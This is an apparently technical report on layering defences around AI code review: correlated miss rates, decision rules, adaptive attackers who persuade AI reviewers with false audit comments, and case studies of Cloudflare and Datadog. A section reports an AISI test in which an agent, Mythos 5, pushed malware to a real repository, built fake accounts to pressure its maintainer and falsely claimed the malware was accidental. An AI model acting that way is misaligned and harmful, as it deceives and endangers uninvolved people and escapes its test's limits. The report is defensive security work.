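Writing such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to late 2025, when leading models became good enough at formal proof to do much of this work. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. Unlike most things an author can submit, a proof is therefore acceptable even from a complete stranger, provided that the stranger didn't also choose the specification.

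Proving that code meets its specification doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several key sizes, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof passed, and only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

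Models that write good code and proofs still struggle to write complete specifications. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to about 95%. When it wrote its own, it solved no more problems than it did without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only some of the required behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) likewise argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the difficulty shifts to turning informal intentions into the right specification.

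An attacker would therefore target the specification or the assumptions behind the proof. Proof languages let a developer assume a fact without proving it, and some also let them mark a step as skipped. The gate should take the specification from the main branch, reject any proof with skipped steps, and ask a person to approve every new assumption. A proof about a translated version of the program leaves another gap. Ma and colleagues' proofs don't apply directly to the Python code that runs, so the team used large-scale testing and auditing models to check that the two versions match.

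Proof is most practical for small, stable components with an exact definition of correct behaviour, such as encryption routines, file-format readers and access rules. Ma and colleagues also produced proofs for 242 of 266 larger Python tasks, but each task already had a correct fix to work from. A new feature usually comes with only a sentence or two describing what it should do.

The bookshop could require the text of every database query to be fixed in the source, with anything a customer types passed separately. Enforcing this narrow property throughout the code would be more useful than trying to prove the whole search page correct. A type checker, which verifies what kind of value each part of a program handles, can enforce it automatically if all queries go through one function. The unsafe query would fail the check, and so would any revision that still pasted the search term into the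 query text. An author who kept such a query would have to switch off the check for that line, which the gate can treat like any other suppression. The check wouldn't reveal whether a query that passes shows customers orders that aren't theirs, so that requirement needs a separate test or rule.

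## How much protection do several layers give together?

Suppose the bookshop's gate has two layers, and each misses 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are unrelated, both layers miss 1% of harmful changes (10% of 10%), so ten in a thousand get through.

Now suppose that one attack in five is hard. Each layer catches all the easy attacks and misses half of the hard ones, so it still misses 10% overall. But a quarter of the hard attacks get past both layers, which is 5% of all attacks, or 50 in 1,000. Neither layer affects the other, and they fail together only because the same attacks are hard for both.

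Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the share of attacks missed slowly. Three layers would miss 2.5% and four would miss 1.25%, whereas multiplying the layers' individual miss rates would give 0.1% and 0.01%.

A shared input, such as the bookshop's audit comment, can have the same effect by making an attack that is otherwise easy to catch harder for two AI reviewers at once.

### The general formula

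For any two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is how often both layers miss the same attack, minus how often they would if their misses were unrelated. In the example it is 5% − 1%, or 4 percentage points. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

Studies usually report the correlation, written ρ, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the conversion:

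covariance = ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the standard deviation for each is 0.3 (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9), so a covariance of 0.04 means a correlation of about 0.44. The share of attacks that both layers miss can't exceed the share that the better layer misses alone, so here it must be between 0% and 10%.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many attacks get past all of them. Suppose each of three layers misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and each pair jointly misses 50. Anywhere from 0 to 50 attacks could then get past all three, so a project has to count the attacks that every layer misses.

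### What software diversity research found

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. Interest has revived now that AI has made extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The best-known test of whether program versions fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes show a threat, then ran every version on the same million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together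 on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system of multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that multiple versions are useless.

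*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why this happens. If θ is the share of possible versions that fail on a given input, two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true. In the bookshop example, θ is 0.5 for the hard fifth of attacks and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.04, the same as the covariance calculated above.

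*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions produced by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one version and easy for another. Using different methods reduces joint failures and can, in theory, make them rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. Suppose the bookshop's AI reviewer misses half of the hard fifth of attacks and none of the others, while static analysis catches all of the hard fifth but misses one in eight of the others. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but no attack gets past both.

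A code gate looks for faults in one program instead of running several. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) adapted the theory to this situation in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They proved that applying the same technique twice never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different techniques can do better than independence predicts. They thought this was more achievable for fault detection than for separately written programs, because engineers can choose techniques that target different faults.

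A gate can also lose this diversity over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make them more alike. Similarly, if a project tunes all its layers on the same known attacks, each layer would score better on those attacks, but the attacks they still miss might overlap more.

### Four stricter reviews of the same 33 attacks

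The code-revision study by Gong and colleagues allows a rough check of the theory on actual code review. Of the 33 attacks that ordinary review had approved, the stronger model missed 15, static analysis 13, the full recheck 11 and the root-cause check 10. If these misses were unrelated, the number of attacks missed by all four would be:

33 × (15/33) × (13/33) × (11/33) × (10/33) ≈ 0.6

The actual number was three, compared with an expected 0.6. If the misses were independent, three or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so they are probably related, but three cases are too few to show how strongly. A relationship would be unsurprising, since three of the four defences ran on the same model, Sonnet 5.

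Combining the defences still looks worthwhile. The best of the four missed 10 attacks on its own, while all four together missed three. Running the supplied exploit, which had the best score of any layer, caught those three but missed four others, including one in the url-parse package that only the stronger model caught.

The comparison includes only attacks that ordinary review had failed to stop, 33 in all, and this affects the apparent correlation. If each of the four defences would also have caught the other 126 attacks in the benchmark, independence would predict about 0.005 joint misses among all 159. The same three joint misses would then be more than 500 times the prediction instead of five times, because adding easy cases that every layer catches increases the correlation. A correlation measured on one set of attacks therefore can't be carried over to another.

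Gong and colleagues also ran the four defences separately, with the attacker revising the code against each one. In a real stack, one version of the change would have to pass all four, which is harder. But the attacker would also get four sets of objections to learn from, so the net effect is unknown.

### Asking the same reviewer again

A project could instead require several approvals from fresh runs of the same reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted their successful attacks, Claude Code approved them again in 76% of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. If repeat reviews were independent, requiring three further approvals would still let through 44% of these attacks on Claude Code and 29% of those on CodeRabbit.

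That calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of approval. The 76% could also arise if about three quarters of the attacks always pass and the rest never do, in which case requiring three more approvals would still let 76% through. The true figure is probably between these two extremes. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies here too, with repeated reviews in place of separate versions.

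Claude Code approved plainly described changes in only 7 of 160 repeat reviews (4.4%), but all seven approvals came from two of the 16 pull requests. Squaring the average rate treats every pull request as equally likely to be approved, and predicts that two reviews in a row would both approve 0.2% of the time. Squaring the rates separately for those two pull requests and the other 14, then averaging across all 16, gives at least 1.5%, about eight times as much.

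Clustering helps the defender when an attacker resubmits the same change. If every pull request had a 4.4% chance of approval in each review, about 36% would be approved at least once in ten reviews. The actual figure was two of 16, or 12.5%.

Requiring repeat approvals would have worked well against a less careful attacker. Of the 170 pull requests that Alexopoulos and colleagues generated without using feedback, 16 were approved, but the most successful of these passed only three of its five repeat reviews. But an attacker with a private copy of the gate could adapt to this rule by testing changes on it until one passes every time.

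### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Using a different model for each review should reduce the overlap, but recent measurements suggest the benefit is modest. None of them involved attacks on code review, so they are only a guide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

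Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

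For a gate in which any reviewer can block a change, the most relevant figure is how often all the reviewers are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) and on 7.9% of a set of coding tasks. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2% for the maths problems. Seventeen cases leave a wide margin of error, and newer models would probably solve some of these problems. But the result supports the earlier point that pairwise correlations can't show how often a whole set of reviewers will fail.

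Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. They used 15 models with downloadable weights and read each model's judgement of simple true-or-false claims from its internal activity. With one method of reading, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

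The formula helps explain this. If two layers each miss 10%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one layer's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces the joint rate to 2.9%. A more accurate second reviewer can therefore add more protection than one from a different company, although some of that gain may be lost if more accurate models also make more similar mistakes.

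### How the decision rule changes the result

The same layers can give very different protection depending on how the gate combines their results. The table uses the layers from the opening example and assumes that each also blocks 1% of sound changes, independently of the others.

| Rule | Attacks let in | Sound changes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two layers may block | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two layers may approve | 15% | 0.01% |
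| The later layer may overrule the earlier one | 10% | 1% |
| Majority of three layers | 10% | 0.03% |

If any single layer can block a change, fewer bad changes are accepted, but the layers' false rejections add up. Four such layers would block 3.9% of sound changes, or about 1,900 of Cloudflare's 48,095 monthly merge requests. The total would be lower if the layers tended to block the same sound changes. A layer with many false alarms is unsuitable for this rule, however good its detection rate.

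If approval from any one layer is enough to let a change through, the layers together protect no better than the weakest one. If one reviewer misses 60% of attacks, at least 60% get in, no matter how good the others are. A project can end up with this rule by accident. In a repository that requires one approval and counts Copilot's, a harmful change can be merged if either Copilot or one colleague approves it. Rerunning a failed review until it passes has the same effect.

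A majority vote doesn't improve security in this example, because each layer has an even chance of missing a hard attack and so does a majority of three. More generally, in Eckhardt and Lee's model, voting helps on inputs that fewer than half of the versions get wrong and hurts on inputs that more than half get wrong. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

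If a later stage can overrule an earlier one, the earlier layer's protection can be lost. In the table, the gate performs no better than the later layer alone. In the *ALIBI* tests, VulTrial's courtroom-style debate could overrule a separate code-only analysis, which removed almost all of that analysis's benefit. A coordinator that can dismiss a specialist's finding creates the same risk.

### What an adaptive attacker does to the sum

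All these percentages are based on a fixed mixture of easy and hard attacks, but an adaptive attacker will submit only hard ones. In the opening example, two layers together miss 25% of hard attacks, compared with 5% of the mixture.

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success further. If each revised submission has an independent 25% chance of success, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Within five, the chance is 76%, up from the 1% first calculated, even though neither layer has become less effective.

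Several layers also give less protection if the gate reports which one blocked a change, because the attacker can then work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a lock with two dials of ten digits each has 100 combinations, but a thief needs at most 20 tries if each dial clicks at the correct digit.

A limit on retries works like a layer because it stops some attacks that the reviewers would eventually approve. It also doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the code, so a persuasive comment can't defeat it. Gong and colleagues' results by round give an idea of its value:

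| Review | Attacks blocked in round 1, of 33 | Still blocked after round 3 | Still blocked after round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary review | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Stronger model | 26 | 18 | 18 |
| Static analysis | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Full recheck | 28 | 22 | 22 |
| Root-cause check | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| Supplied exploit | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Ordinary review did as well when the attacker had one attempt as the root-cause check did when the attacker had five. Retries helped the attacker least against the exploit and static analysis, which caught one and two fewer attacks respectively, while the stronger model caught eight fewer. Repeated attempts seem less effective against evidence from running or scanning the code than against a model's opinion, though the numbers are small.

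A looser limit on retries gives less protection. When the attacker could revise the code, edit the description and reply to Sonnet 5, the success rate was 29.6% after two rounds and 44.0% after five. Honest authors need retries too, so it makes more sense to count only rejections for security reasons, and to count them across related pull requests and accounts so that an attacker can't reset the total by opening a new pull request or switching accounts.

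The limit gives no protection against an attacker who practises on their own copy of the gate, so it helps most when part of the gate is hard to copy, such as a private set of security tests.

A record of past rejections addresses a different weakness, which is that a blocked change can be resubmitted and judged afresh. Showing the reviewer its earlier comments isn't enough. Gong and colleagues' ordinary reviewer had the pull request's history and instructions to check earlier concerns, but the code attack still got past it. The gate itself should record any security block and require stronger evidence before accepting a later version of the change. It should identify the change by the code it touches, since the author can rewrite the title and description.

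### Do stacked checks create false confidence?

One objection to layering is that several weak checks may be worse than none, because people trust them and stop checking for themselves. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could remove security-focused AI review from untrusted contributors' pull requests for this reason. Agreement between models can be weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

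If any layer can block a change by itself and everything else stays the same, adding a layer can't let more attacks in, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to remove one. Even a weak layer is useful if it catches some attacks that the others miss. A check that finds only 10% of attacks could add more protection than one that finds 80%, if another layer already catches all of that 80%.

But everything else may not stay the same. Suppose a human reviewer working alone misses 20% of attacks. The project adds an AI reviewer that misses 25%, and the human starts paying less attention. The two together still miss fewer attacks than the human did alone, as long as the human catches more than a fifth of the attacks that the AI misses. If the human merely confirms the AI's approvals, 25% of attacks get in, up from 20%. The objection is therefore a good reason not to reduce human review just because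 the project has added a layer.

There is good reason to measure the whole gate with planted vulnerabilities instead of multiplying the miss rates of its layers. If none of N planted attacks gets through, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. About 300 attacks without a miss would therefore support a claimed miss rate of no more than 1%. Multiplying four miss rates of 10% gives 0.01%, and supporting that figure would take about 30,000 attacks without a miss. Either result would cover only the kinds of attack in the test.

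## How should the layers be assembled, and what should people decide?

The bookshop's gate can start with the checks that use the fewest resources, because their results help the models and people who review the submission later. It should run every automatic check on every submission, even after one fails, and give the author one combined answer that doesn't reveal which layer objected. The checks run in sandboxed jobs that hold no secrets and load their settings from the main branch.

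### The bookshop's change in the complete gate

Suppose the pull request adds the order search, with the unsafe query and the comment about a security audit.

1. The coverage check compares Git's list of changed files with the text each reviewer will receive. Every file has a reviewer or another suitable check, so the gate continues. It repeats the comparison after the review to confirm what the models actually received.
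2. Static analysis scans the code as it would stand after the merge. It reports nothing, because its SQL injection rule covers the standard database library and the bookshop uses its own wrapper function.
3. A code-only reviewer reads the files without comments, description or commit messages. It reports that a search term reaches the query text.
4. A claim checker lists the author's claims and looks for independent evidence. The security team's log contains no audit of this query, so the gate ignores the comment. A separate reviewer reads everything and judges whether the change does what it should, but it can't cancel the finding from step 3.
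5. The main branch's tests pass, and so do the contributor's own. A security test then sends a search containing a fragment of query language to a sandboxed copy of the site, and gets back another customer's order.
6. The policy program collects the results for this exact commit and blocks the change.
7. The program also calls in a person, because static analysis and the code-only reviewer disagree. A developer who knows the database code confirms the flaw and asks for the safe method. The contributor submits a corrected version, every check runs again, and the developer approves the new commit.
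8. The build system makes a release from the merged commit and sends it to a small share of customers first.

The developer should also add an analysis rule for the wrapper function, so that step 2 catches the next query of this kind.

### Staged release and rollback

If every check had missed the flaw, the release process could still limit the harm. In a staged release, perhaps 5% of customers get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Monitoring software compares the two groups and returns everyone to the old version if the new one behaves worse. For the order search, useful warning signs would include database errors and searches that return an unusual number of orders.

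This works best for faults that ordinary use triggers. The unsafe query behaves normally until someone exploits it, and an attacker who planted it can wait until every customer has the new version. Rolling back can't recover orders that someone has already copied. The live database therefore needs its own restriction, such as a rule that each session can read only one customer's orders. The injected query would then return no other customer's orders, provided it can't change which customer the session belongs to.

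Rollback can fail if a release has changed the database format, because the old code may not be able to read it. The bookshop should therefore release format changes separately and keep them compatible with the previous version. Staff should be able to roll back without waiting for a new review, but only to a build that the gate has already approved.

### What each layer stops, misses and shares

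The middle columns of the table cover the four kinds of failure: the reviewer follows a planted instruction, it accepts a false claim, the gate loses a finding after the review, or the harmful code never reaches the reviewer.

| Layer | Planted instruction | False claim | Lost finding | Unseen code | What it misses | What it shares with other layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage check | No | No | No | Stops | Flaws in code the reviewer did see | Exclusion settings |
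| Static analysis | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Flaws that no rule describes | Exclusion settings |
| Code-only review | Partly | Mostly stops | No | No | Subtle flaws; text hidden in names | Often the same model as the claim checker |
| Claim checking | No | Partly | No | No | Flaws that no claim concerns | The model and the author's text |
| Tests and exploits | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Inputs nobody tried | Build scripts and test files |
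| Policy program | No | No | Stops | Blocks if coverage is missing | Wrong results in the right format | Every layer's result passes through it |
| Human approval | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whatever a tired or misled person overlooks | The author's text and often the AI's summary |
| Staged release | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Flaws nobody triggers during the release | The build system |

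Static analysis and tests count as partial protection against planted instructions and false claims because persuasive text can't change their results, although they catch only some flaws. The last column shows where one mistake could disable several layers. An attacker who can edit the policy program or the main branch's settings doesn't need to fool any reviewer, so both need the strictest protection.

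### Cloudflare's system

Cloudflare runs its AI review before the merge and can block a merge based on the result. In the first month, about 60% of reviews were in the full risk tier, 21% in the middle tier and 19% in the lightest. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds.

Only the full tier is certain to include the security specialist. A change gets that tier if it touches a security-related path such as `auth/` or is longer than 100 lines. The bookshop's unsafe query could fit within ten lines of a file called `search.py`, and would then get only one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator model. An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep a change below them.

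The security specialist's instructions list injection flaws first among the things to report. They exclude theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, and problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. These exclusions keep findings down to about 1.2 per review, but they may also help an attacker whose description makes a real flaw sound theoretical.

Cloudflare counts 159,103 findings in the month but doesn't report how many were correct. The security specialist produced 11,985 and rated 484 of them critical. Cloudflare writes that this share, 4%, is the highest of any specialist, but its own table lists 6,460 critical findings out of 74,898 for the code-quality reviewer, or 8.6%. There are probably fewer separate flaws than findings, since a repeat review must report every unfixed problem again.

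Cloudflare publishes no miss rate, no false-rejection rate and no results from attacks on the system. The closest figure is the count of 288 forced approvals, 0.6% of merge requests, which doesn't cover harmful changes that the system let through. Cloudflare lists what its AI reviewers struggle with, including subtle timing errors and effects on other systems, and says they don't replace human review.

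### Datadog's system

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a model-based detector with a narrower task. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, described the system, BewAIre, in October 2025, when Datadog had nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. A model reads the diff of each pull request merged to a main branch, with some details about the author and repository, and classifies it as malicious or benign. BewAIre splits large diffs into pieces and flags the whole change if any piece is classified as malicious. A malicious verdict alerts a security engineer but doesn't block the merge, which has already happened.

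Datadog's early prototypes raised false alarms on more than 10% of changes. At 10,000 changes a week, that would be over 1,000. Datadog spent six months improving the prompt and test data and excluding patterns known to be safe, and brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week. It also ran the system in shadow mode for several months, with security staff labelling each alert as true or false.

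On a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests, BewAIre's accuracy was above 99.3% and its balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of malicious changes detected and the share of benign changes cleared. Since the system cleared almost every benign change, 93.5% corresponds to detecting about 87% of the malicious ones. The false-alarm rate of 0.03% probably comes from production, because a single false alarm among a few hundred test changes would exceed it.

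Datadog's security testers tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injection and deception, but Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the testers succeeded or how many malicious changes the test set contained. BewAIre detected every malicious commit linked to the known package compromises in Datadog's collection, but these attacks were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Datadog has since added a second stage, which Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. A cheap model screens every change and passes suspicious ones to a stronger agent, which can read other files, check the author's account history and look for quietly reverted commits. On 690 test diffs, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, as errors fell from 18 to one. The second stage removed all 17 false alarms, and the remaining error was a malicious change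 that the system missed.

The second stage can clear an alert, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage has let through. Datadog had this problem when the cheap model accepted imitations of the company's web domains. Datadog fixed it by adding ordinary software that compares every domain in a change with a list of likely imitations.

BewAIre would probably not flag the bookshop's change, because it checks for malicious changes and an unsafe query looks like an ordinary mistake. Cloudflare's security specialist checks for this kind of flaw, if the change reaches it. A company with enough staff to answer the alerts could reasonably run both.

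### Which changes need a person

A person should approve changes to authentication and access rules, because whether such a change is safe often depends on what the project intends. In the login-cookie attack by Wang and colleagues, for example, someone who knew the project's rules could have pointed out that nobody had agreed to the trade-off the AI reviewer accepted.

A person needs to approve changes to build scripts because the scripts often run with the project's credentials. Sun's *Spotting CI/CD misconfigurations before the bots do* describes a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw that presented itself as an autonomous research agent. In March 2026, it spent a week opening pull requests designed to exploit badly configured build automation, including in one of Datadog's repositories. Approval has to come before the automation runs, since a review at merge time would be too late.

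An attacker may also have permission to change the repository already. Lamb and colleagues describe how an attacker used a stolen access token to add a malicious commit to tj-actions, a widely used build tool. The commit appeared to come from a bot that makes routine dependency updates. The attacker then pointed all of the tool's version labels at that commit, so projects that relied on a label received the malicious code. An approval rule that trusts familiar bot names would make this disguise more effective.

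Two people should approve any change to the gate's own settings, which include the policy file, the reviewers' instructions, the skipped paths, the analysis rules and the list of people who may approve. Some settings may sit outside the repository. Cloudflare, for example, can disable a model provider from a central service, and every running job adjusts within five seconds. This is useful in an outage, but such a service needs its own access controls and log, because changes made there never appear in a pull request.

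The other reason to call in a person is that the layers disagree. If the reviewer that reads everything approves the bookshop's change and the code-only reviewer flags it, the audit comment may have caused the approval. The person should see both reviewers' evidence and the code itself, since a summary by another model could repeat the author's argument.

People need a way to force an approval in an emergency, but someone should check afterwards how they have used it. Cloudflare had 288 forced approvals in 30 days, or about ten a day, which is few enough for a second person to examine each one the next morning. Cloudflare records these approvals but doesn't describe a follow-up review.

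### How AI advice affects the person

Human approval adds less protection if people mostly follow the AI. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment in which 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted defects. A third of the reviews started with no prior review, a third with a review by GPT-4, and a third with a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

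Developers found a median of 50% of the defects both with and without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the defects on average, so the developers who used them found few others. These developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned, commenting as a group on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. Even the complete list of defects saved no time, because people still had to check each item.

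The experiment was small and used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The defects were mostly ordinary quality problems, with no attempt at deception. Newer models find more flaws, but a person who checks only the code a model flagged will still miss flaws elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This would take more of the reviewer's time, so it makes most sense for the sensitive changes that require human review.

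Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by coding agents during 2025. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The latest tenth may come mainly from the people who reviewed the most, so the comparison between halves is more reliable.

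Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals would be justified. They advise rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by one person. Both measures take so little effort that teams can adopt them without waiting for firmer evidence.

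Evidence on alert fatigue comes mostly from practitioners. Cloudflare found that without strict limits, its AI reviewers produced speculative warnings that developers would soon ignore. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complain that the amount of code has grown while the number of reviewers has not. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and of people's tendency to trust automated advice. Until then, a project can test its human reviewers by occasionally planting a flaw in their queue, provided they have agreed to this and a lock prevents the merge.

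### When an agent pressured a maintainer

An attacker can also target the person directly. In July 2026, this happened by accident during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran 122 tests in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the developers' usual cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

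Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* how the agent reached a real project. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. The agent then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and chose a public repository that it believed the machine downloaded software from. The repository's developers had no connection with the test.

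AISI (2026) reports that the agent submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The Record adds that the agent timed the fake endorsements to look like independent feedback and emailed the developers under invented names. When a GitHub user exposed the malware, the agent claimed to have included it by accident. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

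Like the bookshop's audit comment, the fake endorsements were unverifiable and controlled by a single author. A gate should count approvals only from accounts that already have the right to approve, and give no weight to supportive comments from anyone else. Requiring a second approver for sensitive changes also helps a maintainer under pressure, who can truthfully say that they can't merge the change alone.

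A project also can't protect itself by asking a coding agent whether its change is harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually acknowledged when asked directly that this would harm a real person. Six of the seven models tested often attacked despite giving such answers. The exception, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test.

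### Testing the whole gate

The bookshop can test its gate on a private copy of the repository. It first creates a set of seeded flaws by reversing the fixes for its past vulnerabilities. Each flaw needs a control, and the original fix works well because it touches the same code. The test set should also include ordinary feature changes. The test measures whether the gate would have merged each change, regardless of what the individual reviewers concluded.

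Every seeded flaw should come with both a plain description and a persuasive one. Some of these test cases should stay hidden from the people who tune the gate, who might otherwise improve its score only on examples they have seen. Because verdicts vary between runs, the gate should review each change several times.

The bookshop can measure how the gate performs against an adaptive attacker by authorising a tester to revise submissions based on the gate's responses. The tester would have the same access as a real contributor and a fixed number of attempts. An attempt should count as a success only if the code is merged and the exploit works. The report should give the success rate after each attempt, so that the bookshop can choose a limit on resubmissions.

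AISI's experience suggests that if the tester is an AI agent, the test needs its own safeguards. The agent should have no route to the open internet, live monitoring should be able to stop it, and someone should confirm that it can complete the task within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

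Switching off each layer in turn shows what it contributes. Suppose the complete gate lets in three of 100 seeded flaws. Without static analysis it lets in 11, so static analysis catches eight flaws that the other layers miss. Without the claim checker it still lets in three, so the claim checker adds nothing on this set. Before removing it, the bookshop should check whether the set contained enough false claims to test it. With fixed examples, one run that records every layer's result is enough for these comparisons, as long as the layers don't influence each other. An adaptive test needs a new run for each arrangement, because the attacker would respond differently to each one.

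The bookshop should also make each layer crash or time out deliberately and confirm that the gate blocks the change.

All these tests need repeating when a model, prompt or policy changes, and they should cover backup models too. When a model is overloaded, Cloudflare's system switches to an older one from the same family, which the company may not have tested recently. Datadog adds examples to its test set every week and regularly tries new models, although it reports that most of its improvement came from better prompts and data. A small difference between two models, such as four misses versus eight among 100 seeded flaws, could easily be chance.

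### Costs for a small project and a large company

Cloudflare's average review cost $1.19 in spring 2026. With repeat reviews, that comes to about $3.25 per merge request, or $156,000 a month. The table applies the same prices to a project with 40 pull requests a month. It assumes that a code-only review costs as much as an ordinary one and that a person spends 30 minutes on one change in ten.

| | Small project (40 changes a month) | Large company (48,095 changes a month) |
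| --- | --- | --- |
| AI review, per month | $130 | $156,000 |
| Additional code-only review, per month | $130 | $156,000 |
| Human review, per month | 2 hours | 2,400 hours |
| One test with 100 seeded flaws and 100 controls | $480 | $480 |

The human reviews would occupy about 15 people full time at the large company, so it has a strong reason to keep the list of sensitive changes short. It also needs to choose carefully where to use stricter AI reviews, because the root-cause check tested by Gong and colleagues cost more than four times as much as an ordinary review. Testing costs almost nothing by comparison, even if the company repeats every example ten times.

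Datadog's two-stage design shows that asking a narrow question can greatly reduce costs. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a software package of median size costs 2.5 cents, assuming that 95% of packages never reach the expensive second stage. If a typical pull request cost the same, checking 10,000 a week would cost about $250 a week.

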